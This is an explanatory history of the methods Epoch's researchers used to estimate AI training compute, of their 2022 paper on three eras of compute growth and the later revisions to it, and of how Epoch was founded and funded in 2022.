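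The shortcut needs only two numbers, which developers of language models usually published at the time, so these models were easy to add to the spreadsheet without knowing the chips or their utilisation rate. It underestimates compute for models that reuse their parameters. For AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters, it gives 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a tenth of the correct figure. It greatly overestimates compute for mixture-of-experts models such as Switch, which leave many of their parameters unused, unless the reader counts only the parameters in use.

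The original transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, shows a smaller version of the same problem. It has 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But Epoch AI counts about 62 million of those parameters in embedding tables, which need no arithmetic. Counting operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. OpenAI estimated 7.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2018. The shortcut also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with text length. In this example, which assumes texts of only 20 tokens, these comparisons make up about 3% of the operations in the layers that perform them.

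### Checking the factor of three

OpenAI had estimated training compute by multiplying the forward pass's compute by three, without much explanation. In 2021 Hobbhahn and Sevilla examined whether this was right, in a study that is now on Epoch AI's website.

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters. In the backward pass it does two calculations of about the same size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. The first layer has no previous layer, so it skips the second calculation. Finally, training updates the parameters, once for each batch of examples. The ratio is therefore

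backward ÷ forward = (first layer + 2 × other layers + update) ÷ (first layer + other layers)

where "first layer" and "other layers" stand for their operations in the forward pass. The simplest kind of update takes two operations per parameter. In a fully connected network that trains on one example at a time, this is as much work as the forward pass itself, and the ratio can reach 3:1. With large batches the update hardly matters. If nearly all the work is in the first layer, the ratio falls to 1:1, and in a deep network it is close to 2:1.

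Hobbhahn tested this with a profiler, a program that records the operations a chip performs. In a network with nearly all its parameters in the first layer, the ratio approached 1:1 as the batches grew. In a network with a single input, and so almost no parameters in the first layer, it fell from near 3:1 towards 2:1. In a small image network, it rose towards 2:1 from well below as Hobbhahn added layers. The measurements matched the theory, but the profiler missed some operations, so Hobbhahn and Sevilla couldn't completely rule out a mistake.

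Modern networks are deep and train on large batches, so a ratio of 2:1 is a safe assumption for most of them. Where it is wrong, the error is usually limited. With the simplest kind of update, the multiplier for the forward pass ranges from two to four, so using three overestimates training compute by half at worst and underestimates it by a quarter. More complex updates can raise the multiplier above four, but only in unusual cases, because large batches make the update's compute negligible. Two appendices in the guide use a multiplier of 3.5, apparently left over from an earlier draft, which would raise an estimate by 17%.

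### Measuring utilisation

The utilisation rate was much less certain. Hobbhahn tried to measure it by training 13 image classifiers on a P100, an NVIDIA chip available through Google's online service Colab. For each one, Hobbhahn divided the number of operations by the training time and compared the result with the chip's peak speed. Most rates were between 30% and 75%, and larger batches usually had slightly higher rates.

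Counting the operations was the hard part. Several programs could count a forward pass correctly, but the only one that also covered the backward pass made strange errors. In one network it counted a single operation 16 times, and in others it recorded no operations where there clearly were some. Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but couldn't restore the missing operations. As a check, Hobbhahn also multiplied the forward-pass count from a more reliable program by three, which often gave similar rates.

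Another uncertainty could have doubled every rate. Hobbhahn counted each multiply-add as one operation, although NVIDIA counts it as two in its peak speeds. He assumed that the software had switched to 16-bit numbers, which would double the chip's peak speed and cancel out the difference. If it hadn't switched, the highest rates would have been around 150%, which is impossible, so the assumption was probably right for those networks at least.

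Two of the classifiers, MobileNet and EfficientNet, used only about 4% of the chip's capacity. Hobbhahn thought this implausible and suspected that the profiler had miscounted an unusual type of layer. But that can't fully explain the low rates, because they were also low when calculated from the other program's counts.

 The chip may really have spent most of its time waiting for data.

Large language models train on many chips at once, so utilisation rates measured on a single chip are a poor guide to theirs, and Sevilla and colleagues relied on other people's figures instead. Cotra's report used 10% for developers who don't try hard to optimise and 25% for large projects that do. A team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft had set out to raise utilisation and reached up to 52%, and Google reported 56.5% for its chat model LaMDA. The guide's defaults were 40% for other models and 30% for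 large language models, a rate that would put LaMDA's training compute at just over half the true figure.

### How well the two methods agree

OpenAI had estimated several models both ways. Besides AlexNet, they included the translation system Seq2Seq, the image classifier VGG, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, and Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. Multiplying out OpenAI's inputs gives these results:

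| System | From operations (FLOP) | From hardware (FLOP) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.02 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.02 |
| Seq2Seq | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |

Some of OpenAI's published totals differ from these. For Seq2Seq, its total from operations is a third lower than the figure its inputs give. The two estimates for Deep Speech 2 agree partly because OpenAI assumed a utilisation rate of 50%. At its usual 33%, they would differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

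The volunteers ran the same check on a few models from their own list and found that the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. They concluded that most of their figures were probably accurate to within a factor of about two. When they later fitted trends to the data, they allowed for this uncertainty by repeatedly multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two.

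That margin may be optimistic for the list as a whole. Both calculations are possible only for well-documented models, and the estimates most likely to be wrong are for papers that omit the chip, number format or training time. The volunteers explained each estimate in its spreadsheet cell so that anyone could check it. Few people suggested corrections, possibly because there were few mistakes or because few people checked.

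For forecasting, though, a factor-of-two error is tolerable. It equals 0.3 OOM, or six months of growth at the rate the group later found, and the list spans many orders of magnitude. Random errors in individual models largely average out, and an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate. A gradual change in utilisation would distort the growth rate if estimators kept using the same default. But a rise from the 33% that OpenAI assumed in 2018 to LaMDA's 56.5% in early 2022 would distort it by only about 0.06 OOM a year, which is small next to growth of 0.6 OOM a year.

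The estimates cover only the final training run, including any preliminary training on a larger dataset. They leave out the trial runs in which developers compare designs and settings, because papers rarely report them. The figures are therefore suitable for comparing models, but they understate what a developer has to spend to produce one, and spending was one of the quantities Cotra had to project. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* later asked researchers to publish their compute usage routinely, partly so that forecasters could tell how much of AI's progress comes from scale and how much from new algorithms.

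## The February 2022 paper on three eras of training compute

In February 2022 Sevilla and colleagues used their estimates to work out how fast training compute had grown. Their dataset covered 123 systems, three times as many as any earlier one. It ran from Theseus, a maze-solving robot mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in the early 1950s, to language models from the start of 2022. They divided the period into three eras. Compute grew slowly until about 2010 and much faster afterwards. The third era began in late 2015, when a few companies started to train a separate class of very large models. The first two eras have held up well, but the third was the weakest part of the paper, and Sevilla and colleagues listed it on Epoch's website among their more speculative contributions.

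To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to pass one of the notability tests that the group later used for model sizes, such as having 1,000 citations. When two papers described the same system, the authors kept the more influential one. They found candidates in literature reviews, older datasets, lists of highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals. Papers from 2020 onwards hadn't had time to collect citations, so the authors selected those using their own judgement. Their judgement matters most for the third era, which relies heavily on recent models.

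The authors fitted straight lines to the logarithms of compute. They also did the bootstrapping that Sevilla had decided against for the parameter counts, resampling 1,000 times for each line, and reported 95% intervals. Before fitting, they dropped any system whose compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for its time, on a logarithmic scale. That removed five systems, many of them from fields new to machine learning, such as poker. It left the 118 in one version of the main chart, though other charts and tables have a few more or fewer. The authors kept unusually large systems because they wanted to study the models that pushed the limits.

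### The acceleration around 2010

| Systems | Number | Growth (OOM a year) | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law. Researchers would have seen roughly that growth if they had kept their budgets steady and bought newer, faster computers. The estimate is loose because it is based on only 19 systems over 58 years, or about one every three years.

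The six-month doubling after 2010 is much better supported. A single trend line through all 98 systems since 2010 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and so does a line that leaves out the very large models, so this result doesn't depend on the third era. Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 gives 5.7 months. Vision systems doubled their compute every 6.0 months and language systems every 4.8. Only the 13 game-playing systems showed no consistent trend, perhaps because different games are effectively separate fields.

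"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" dates the start of the deep learning era to 2010 rather than to AlexNet's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest, because little about AlexNet was entirely new. Other researchers had trained neural networks on graphics chips by 2006, and networks with as many layers as AlexNet existed by 2010. Speech-recognition laboratories also took up deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before the contest.

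Faster chips can explain only a small part of the growth. In a summary by Heim, Sevilla and colleagues put the increase in training compute over 12 years at a factor of 55 million, while the world's best supercomputer became only about 245 times faster. Developers must have used many more chips, or used them for longer, and paid for it. (The summary on Epoch's website gives an increase of 10 billion since 2010. The trend line supports the 55 million. The larger figure is closer to what one gets by comparing a small system from 2010 with the largest of 2022.)

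The group had first found that model sizes grew steadily through 2011 and 2012, but the growth rate of compute roughly tripled at about that time. If sizes kept growing at their old pace, most of the extra compute must have gone into training on more examples, or into designs that use each parameter more often. Sevilla told Time that people realised around 2010 that training bigger models didn't bring the diminishing returns they had expected. That would explain why they used more compute, but it only partly fits the parameter counts, because model sizes didn't start growing faster until years later.

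### The difference from OpenAI's 3.4 months

In 2018, OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, which made growth look almost twice as fast. Sevilla and colleagues included more systems, covered a longer period and treated the very large models separately. To see which of these differences mattered, they refitted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. The table gives doubling times in months, with the number of systems in brackets.

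| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19) |

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" used twice as many systems as OpenAI and still found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months over the period OpenAI had studied. OpenAI's small sample therefore hadn't distorted its figure, which described those five years fairly well, though growth slowed afterward.

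In the table, the doubling time for all systems is longer over the whole period than in either half because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the second half starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A few huge systems near the end of OpenAI's period, above all DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, pulled the first line up, while the second line starts at the level of the more ordinary models around them. OpenAI published its trend in May 2018, just after this peak.

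The authors thought that either the longer period or the separate treatment of large models was enough to explain the disagreement. Their results support the longer period better. Extending the data to 2022 lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 5.7 months. Removing the large models from OpenAI's period lengthens it only to 4.5 months, with an interval of 3.2 to 7.8 months that includes both OpenAI's estimate and their own.

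In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found, contrary to OpenAI, that growth had nearly stopped, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues thought that OpenAI and Lyzhov had both drawn one line through two kinds of model, and this was their main argument for a third era. If companies suddenly start to build a much more expensive class of model, a single line will look very steep while that class is appearing and nearly flat afterwards.

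### The case for a third era

The large-scale era begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in late 2015, and includes GPT-3. The authors first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. They settled on counting a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. They applied this rule only to the years after the supposed split, and acknowledged that the data allowed other interpretations.

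When the group announced the paper online, one reader called the distinction suspicious because the authors seemed to have relabeled a handful of the most expensive models each year. The reader asked why Microsoft's Turing-NLG, EleutherAI's GPT-J and Google's GShard and Switch weren't large-scale, unless it was only because someone had trained a bigger model in the same year. Another reader agreed that these four belonged in the new era.

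The authors replied that the suspicion was reasonable, and that they had chosen the models partly by intuition and partly for convenience. They accepted that 13 models, including Turing-NLG, GShard and Switch, could be classified either way, which is a lot for a group of 16 to 20. But they stood by the era because they believed that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship models around 2016, and a single trend explained that jump less well.

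The objectors seem to have been right about the individual models. Epoch AI now estimates that training took 1.6 × 10²² FLOP for Turing-NLG, 4.8 × 10²² for a dense version of GShard and 8.2 × 10²² for Switch. When Turing-NLG came out in February 2020, the paper's trend lines were at about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for regular models and 1.3 × 10²³ for large ones, so Turing-NLG was a factor of 13 above the regular line and a factor of 8 below the large-scale one. GShard and Switch were even closer to the large-scale line, less than a factor of four below it.

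The authors also admitted that they should have shown results for other thresholds, and the paper now includes them. The choice of threshold has little effect on the growth rates. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 enlarges the large-scale group from 20 models to 32, but lengthens that group's doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6, and that of the remaining models from 6.0 months to 6.7.

However, stable slopes don't show that there are two kinds of model. The rule would have picked out a large-scale group of about the size observed even if compute had followed one trend with ordinary scatter. In a normal distribution, about 22% of values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average, and 19 of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022 in one of the paper's tables, or 24%, were large-scale. Under that single trend, if the standard deviation were one order of magnitude, models above the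 threshold would also use about 50 times as much compute, on average, as those below it. Better evidence would be a range of compute that few models occupied. The group looked for this kind of gap in its paper on model sizes a few months later, but one seems unlikely here, with 13 models on the border.

The evidence about spending depends less on the threshold. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" cited outside estimates, which it described as rough, of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures suggest that some companies had begun to spend far more than before. But the estimates fall from one model to the next, which looks more like a burst of spending on game-playing systems than the start of a lasting trend.

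### How far ahead the large models were, and how fast they grew

Accounts of the paper disagree about how much more compute large-scale models used than regular ones. The abstract gives 10 to 100 times, the conclusion and the website give two to three orders of magnitude, and InfoQ (2022), a news site for software developers, reported one or two. Most of the disagreement arises because the gap narrowed over time. The paper's fitted trend for large-scale models starts at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, when the trend for regular models is at 3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of about 1,300, or about three orders of magnitude. By early 2022, when the paper came out, the trends had reached 6 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²², a ratio of 30, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

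The gap was closing because training compute grew more slowly for large-scale models than for regular ones. At the paper's fitted rates, regular models would catch up in about 2027, so the third era would be temporary.

They offered several possible reasons for the slower growth. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 made graphics chips scarce and expensive. Spreading one training run over many machines required specialised engineers. Budgets couldn't keep multiplying once a single project cost around $10 million, as Google's T5 language models may have. Companies might also have trained larger models without publishing them. But they acknowledged that the slowdown might just be noise, and the intervals for the two groups do overlap.

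The slowdown in the growth of record training compute depended largely on two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master. An appendix covers only the models that set a new record for compute, much as a reader had proposed for parameter counts in 2021. With the two systems included, the record doubled about once a year after 2015, according to the text, though the accompanying table gives 8.5 months. Without them, it doubled every 7.5 months, close to the 7.2 months before 2016. Removing them adds records to the list, because later models no longer have to beat them.

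The choice of systems could bias the faster trend too. The authors expected a larger dataset to include more little-cited papers, which tend to describe systems trained with less compute. If these came evenly from every period, the trend line would move down without changing its slope. But minor papers from decades ago are harder to find than recent ones, so a larger sample would probably make growth before 2010 look slightly slower. The dataset also had much the same biases as the 2021 list, including a preference for models that seemed notable, which tend to be large and recent. This preference may well have shortened the estimated doubling times, since a line from typical systems in 2010 to unusually large ones in 2021 is too steep, although the authors thought it had lengthened them.

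### What each rate implies over ten years

Compute that doubles every six months grows about a million-fold in ten years (20 doublings). If it doubles every ten months, it grows about 4,000-fold (12 doublings). At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, it would grow about 40-billion-fold (35 doublings).

The largest training runs in early 2022 took around 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten years at the slow rate would bring them to 4 × 10²⁷, still below Cotra's lowest anchor, at 10²⁸. The six-month rate would bring them to 10³⁰, a tenth of the 10³¹ for the short-horizon neural network. OpenAI's rate would bring them to 4 × 10³⁴, past the medium-horizon network. The fastest of these trends would become unaffordable long before then, and Heim thought that even the six-month pace was probably unsustainable. But a forecaster projecting the largest runs still had to decide whether they followed the regular trend or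 the large-scale one, and that choice changed the ten-year result by a factor of 250.

### Later data

By May 2024 the database had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. Epoch AI refitted the trend and found that compute had grown 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. That is a doubling every 5.9 months, so the main finding of 2022 still held with three times as much data. Growth since the first paper was 4.4-fold a year, but with so few years of data the interval was 1.5 to 11.8.

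Epoch AI dropped its old threshold for the largest models and defined a frontier model as one whose training run was among the ten largest when it was released. This definition doesn't depend on frontier models being a separate category, and it is less sensitive to a few extreme values. Using the top 5 or top 20 instead made little difference. Training compute for frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, and Epoch AI recommended 4- to 5-fold a year as a summary of recent growth for both frontier and notable models.

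Epoch AI also applied the old threshold to the new data and got growth of 3.7-fold a year, compared with the 2.3-fold estimated in 2022. The new figure covers 2010 to 2024 and the old one covered 2016 to 2022, so some of the increase may come from including the early years, when growth was fast.

Growth at the frontier still slowed. In each of 1,000 resamplings, a line with a bend or a jump fitted the frontier models better than a straight one. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, the change came around 2018, and compute has since grown 4.2-fold a year, doubling every 5.8 months. That fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. A possible explanation is that before 2018 developers were using much less compute than they could have and raised it quickly once they saw that using more worked, but that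 beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Epoch AI wasn't confident in this explanation.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had also concluded that compute growth for the largest models appeared to be slowing. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* kept the split at September 2015. It found that the training cost of large-scale systems had grown by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since then, compared with 0.49 for all systems since 2009. The third era therefore influenced other work before Epoch AI dropped the definition.

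Models that came after GPT-3 provide a more direct test. Epoch AI checked its new rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, a May 2020 model that took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The table shows the same projection using the two doubling times from the 2022 paper, and adds Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Release | Projection, doubling every 10 months (FLOP) | Projection, doubling every 6 months (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
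|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The six-month rate comes within a factor of 1.5 each time. The third era's slower ten-month rate, applied to the largest models, is too low by a factor of 7 for GPT-4 and 23 for Grok 4.

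A later change in the database removed much of the original reason for the era. If GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, then AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The current table in Epoch AI's analysis lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, some 300 times less. AlphaZero is now listed at 1.1 × 10²⁰, which is about 230 times AlexNet's compute rather than almost five orders of magnitude more. The most likely reason is that the new figures leave out the games these systems played against themselves, which accounted for most of their compute. That computation happened either way, so this would be a decision about what to count. But it removes the 2017 peak, and the largest run in the table before 2018 is now GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. From GNMT to GPT-3, the record doubled about every eight months, which is slower than the main trend but much faster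 than the near-standstill that Lyzhov found.

The same analysis fits a single line to 428 notable models since 2010, with no third era. It puts growth in training compute at 4.7-fold a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), although its opening sentence still gives 4.4-fold. For frontier language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval four to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months. The evidence for the past year is thin. The largest known training run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, but at fivefold growth a year the record should have risen about eightfold by November 2026. Either developers have trained much larger models without revealing enough to estimate their compute, or growth has slowed.

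Growth in training compute at the frontier slowed somewhere between 2016 and 2019, from a very fast rate to about the same rate as for other models. That slowdown is all that remains of the third era, which no longer holds up as a separate class of models with its own slower trend.

### Reception

The paper quickly reached readers outside machine learning. In June 2022, The Economist published a chart of the compute behind systems from Theseus to Google's PaLM in *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress*, crediting the paper and Our World in Data. That December, Max Roser used the same dataset for the largest chart in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence*. Roser repeated the 20-month and six-month doubling times but left out the third era, then cited Cotra's forecast as an example of how such trends could be used.

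Governments came across the work in the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which advised them on how to plan for the computing power their AI strategies would need. Its summary cited the paper alongside OpenAI's for the claim that compute requirements had grown hundreds of thousands of times since 2012, which agrees with the rise of about 600,000-fold in the paper's trend line. But the summary wrongly gave the unit as operations per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the total work done. Heim had contributed to the drafting, so the citation isn't independent evidence of the paper's reach. Our World in Data has kept its chart up to date, and in December 2026 *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023) marked which figures came from developers and which were Epoch AI's own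 estimates.

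## The founding of Epoch and its first grant, April to June 2022

When the paper on the three eras came out in February 2022, its authors were students, volunteers and researchers with other jobs. By the end of June the group had a name, a director, a grant of almost $2 million and several full-time jobs to fill. Sevilla, the organisation and a journalist have each described how this happened, but their accounts differ on Open Philanthropy's role.

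### From side project to organisation

In the Hear This Idea interview, Sevilla said that after the group had started to grow, Open Philanthropy approached him and offered him work on its own models of AI. He accepted, and the foundation also gave him some money for his side projects. He didn't say when the offer came or which models he worked on.

In Henshall's profile for *TIME*, Sevilla took the initiative by pausing his doctorate and calling for volunteers. Those who answered became the first Epoch team. They published their findings in early 2022 to an enthusiastic response, and Sevilla then asked philanthropic donors for money. Henshall doesn't mention any work for Open Philanthropy. In the shorter history on Epoch AI's page about itself, *Making sense of AI*, volunteers started collecting data in 2021 because they thought the industry needed more rigour and less hype, and they founded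 Epoch after the success of the 2022 paper. The page omits both the doctorate and Open Philanthropy, and refers readers to Henshall for more.

The two accounts of the funding are compatible if Open Philanthropy first hired Sevilla and he later asked it for a larger grant. But the grants listed in Sevilla's *cv* include nothing from Open Philanthropy before its 2022 grant to Epoch. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* also starts with that grant, though it covers only donations of $70,000 or more. Open Philanthropy may have paid Sevilla a smaller sum before then, or paid him personally. His wording in the interview could also refer to the 2022 grant itself.

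*TIME* first reported that Sevilla had paused his doctorate after the group published its findings. On 6 June 2024, the day after the profile appeared, the magazine corrected this to say that he had paused it before publication. His CV dates the pause to 2022. If the correction and the CV are both right, he paused it in January or early February of that year, after he had called for volunteers. He posted his first call on LessWrong in the first half of 2021 and repeated it on the Effective Altruism Forum that July, and most of the future founders had joined by the end of the year. Henshall probably compressed a year of events into a sentence or two.

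In the interview, Sevilla spoke of a wider programme on technological forecasting, but the CV also shows that his main subject at Aberdeen was how to explain the conclusions of Bayesian networks, which model how some events make others more or less likely. The spreadsheet therefore had little to do with the research his European grant was paying for, which may be one reason he had to choose between them.

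The group decided to form an organisation at its first retreat, in April 2022, and chose the name Epoch there with the help of a Twitter poll, according to a photo caption in Henshall's profile. An epoch is a period of history and also, in machine learning, one complete pass through the training data. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* also gives April 2022 as the founding date.

Epoch announced its founding on its website two months later, on 23 June according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Epoch AI. The founders posted the announcement on two forums on 27 June.

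| Event | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for volunteers | First half of 2021, then 1 July 2021 | Sevilla's posts |
| Pause of the doctorate | Probably January or early February 2022 | Sevilla's CV and *TIME*'s correction |
| Paper on compute trends | February 2022 | The paper |
| Offer of work from Open Philanthropy | Unknown | Sevilla's interview |
| Retreat and choice of name | April 2022 | Caption in *TIME*; the impact report confirms the month of founding |
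| First grant | June 2022 | Open Philanthropy's grant record |
| Announcement | 23 June 2022 on the website, 27 June on the forums | Forum entry and the posts |

### The founders and their advisers

Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues named seven founders in *Announcing Epoch* (2022). The table combines the biographies in the copy of that announcement on Epoch AI's website with the affiliations that Villalobos and colleagues gave in their July 2022 paper on model sizes.

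| Founder | Background | Other affiliation in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Mathematics and computer engineering | University of Aberdeen |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Strategy for the forecasting site Metaculus; work at the Future of Humanity Institute; consulting for the British government | MIT's computer science laboratory |
| Lennart Heim | Computing hardware and AI governance | Centre for the Governance of AI |
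| Pablo Villalobos | Mathematics and computer science; software engineering | None |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Forecasting models of AI | University of Tübingen |
| Anson Ho | Physics | None |
| Eduardo Infante-Roldán | Software development | Not an author of the paper |

Six of the seven founders were among the 2021 dataset's nine authors. The seventh, Infante-Roldán, helped maintain the website. The dataset's other three authors, Cerón, Burtell and Nanjajjar, didn't become founders. Sevilla became director, and Besiroglu's title is associate director.

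Epoch's two advisers were Tom Davidson, of Open Philanthropy, and Neil Thompson, who was at the same MIT laboratory as Besiroglu. The announcement originally listed the laboratory as a close collaborator, alongside Open Philanthropy and the research group Rethink Priorities, and the Alignment Forum version still does. The founders removed the laboratory from the Effective Altruism Forum version and explained in a footnote that they worked with individual researchers at MIT but weren't allowed to use MIT's name to suggest a partnership.

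### The grant and the fiscal sponsor

Open Philanthropy awarded Epoch $1,960,000 in June 2022, according to its grant record, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. As general support, the money wasn't tied to a particular project. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and described Epoch's work as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting the development of transformative AI. It gave no other reason for the grant.

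The record doesn't give an end date for the grant either, but Epoch's later fundraising suggests one. In its 2022 impact report, Epoch asked donors for about $2.64 million for October 2023 to September 2024 and $3.42 million for the year after. The money it already had was therefore meant to last until about the end of September 2023, some 15 months after the announcement. Over those months, the grant comes to about $130,000 a month. Epoch was planning to grow, since it requested $220,000 a month for the next year.

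Most of the new money probably went to salaries. In June the founders said they expected to hire two to four full-time people that summer, at $60,000 to $80,000 a year. By the time of the impact report, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees. *Epoch is hiring a Research Data Analyst*, a job notice from late 2022, offered $60,000 to $70,000 for reading machine learning papers, extracting the key figures and keeping the datasets accurate. Volunteers had done much the same work in their spare time in 2021.

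Epoch wasn't yet a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities, which does research for charities and grantmakers, acted as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes legal responsibility for a project and holds its money, but doesn't provide the funding. Sponsors usually charge a fee, as Rethink Priorities did for projects run by outsiders. It oversaw those projects' finances and operations, while their founders kept control of decisions.

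The sponsor's special projects team could also handle budgets, accounts, contracts, recruitment and the website. Not every fiscal sponsor does this, and it mattered to a small group of researchers about to hire. In a testimonial quoted in Greig and Fargo's *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Sevilla said that Epoch couldn't have managed its recent hiring rounds without the team, and that the team had saved it hundreds of hours. Rethink Priorities' own AI governance researchers also advised Epoch.

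### The mission and the two lines of research

The founders said that Epoch "seeks to clarify when and how" transformative AI would be developed. They considered these the core questions for grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. The "how" included the speed of development. In a footnote on Epoch's website, they cited an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that work on making AI safe depends a good deal on how quickly AI advances once it becomes powerful.

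This was more ambitious than the purpose of the first spreadsheet. In 2021 the volunteers had wanted to help researchers and forecasters see how models had grown, and to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models. They didn't set out to predict when transformative AI would arrive themselves. Even the compute paper was exploratory, Sevilla told Hear This Idea, although the group was particularly interested in any sudden changes in the trend.

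Epoch's 2022 agenda had two lines of research. The first was to collect data on the previous two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extend them into the future. The second was to build quantitative forecasting models using methods from economics and statistics. Epoch planned to take values for the models from the trends, and to use the models to decide which trends were worth measuring.

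The biological anchors report is an example of the first connection. Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices and spending imply that from 2025 on, the compute in the largest training run would grow by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. The compute paper had found past growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 500 and the second by a million. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly in the future than in the past, so the measurement doesn't refute her assumptions. But a forecaster who keeps them has to explain why growth should fall by more than half.

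Shortly after the compute paper, the group published what Sevilla called a "rather naive" model of future training compute. It assumed that hardware would keep improving at a constant rate and that investment would keep growing until companies couldn't afford any more. Its results depend on the price of computing and the point at which spending stops growing. A list of models and their FLOP totals contains neither, so to improve the projection, a forecaster needs data on chip prices and training costs more than a longer list of old models.

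The shift towards forecasting had begun before the announcement. Ho had already written summaries of two forecasting models, Cotra's and Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson's model, also for Open Philanthropy, bases its estimate largely on how long researchers have been trying to build human-level AI without success. The founders presented the summaries as the start of a series. They also kept open the option of researching AI governance when they were well placed to do it, and said they wanted to help create a field of AI forecasting by sharing data and tools. In 2024 Sevilla told Henshall that they hoped to lay the basis for rigorous study of AI, as the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change.

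### Whether to publish everything

Two days after the forum announcement, a reader named ofer asked how Epoch decided what to study and publish. Ofer wrote that work on the future of AI could be very useful, but could also do harm if it made more people excited about scaling up models. The Economist had presented the group's data under the heading "The blessings of scale".

Sevilla replied that anyone on staff could object when a colleague announced a plan to publish something. The staff would then discuss it and wouldn't publish if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, case by case. He remembered three detailed discussions of such objections, none of which had led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, the group had dropped a project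 or removed information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

He also thought that people worried about AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss these matters openly. Large companies already had huge incentives to invest in AI, so talk of scaling was unlikely to persuade them to invest much more. Google cited the compute paper when it announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023, but it had been building very large models for years, so the citation is poor evidence that Epoch influenced its spending. The argument about incentives is weaker for smaller companies, investors and governments, many of which had not yet committed much money to large models.

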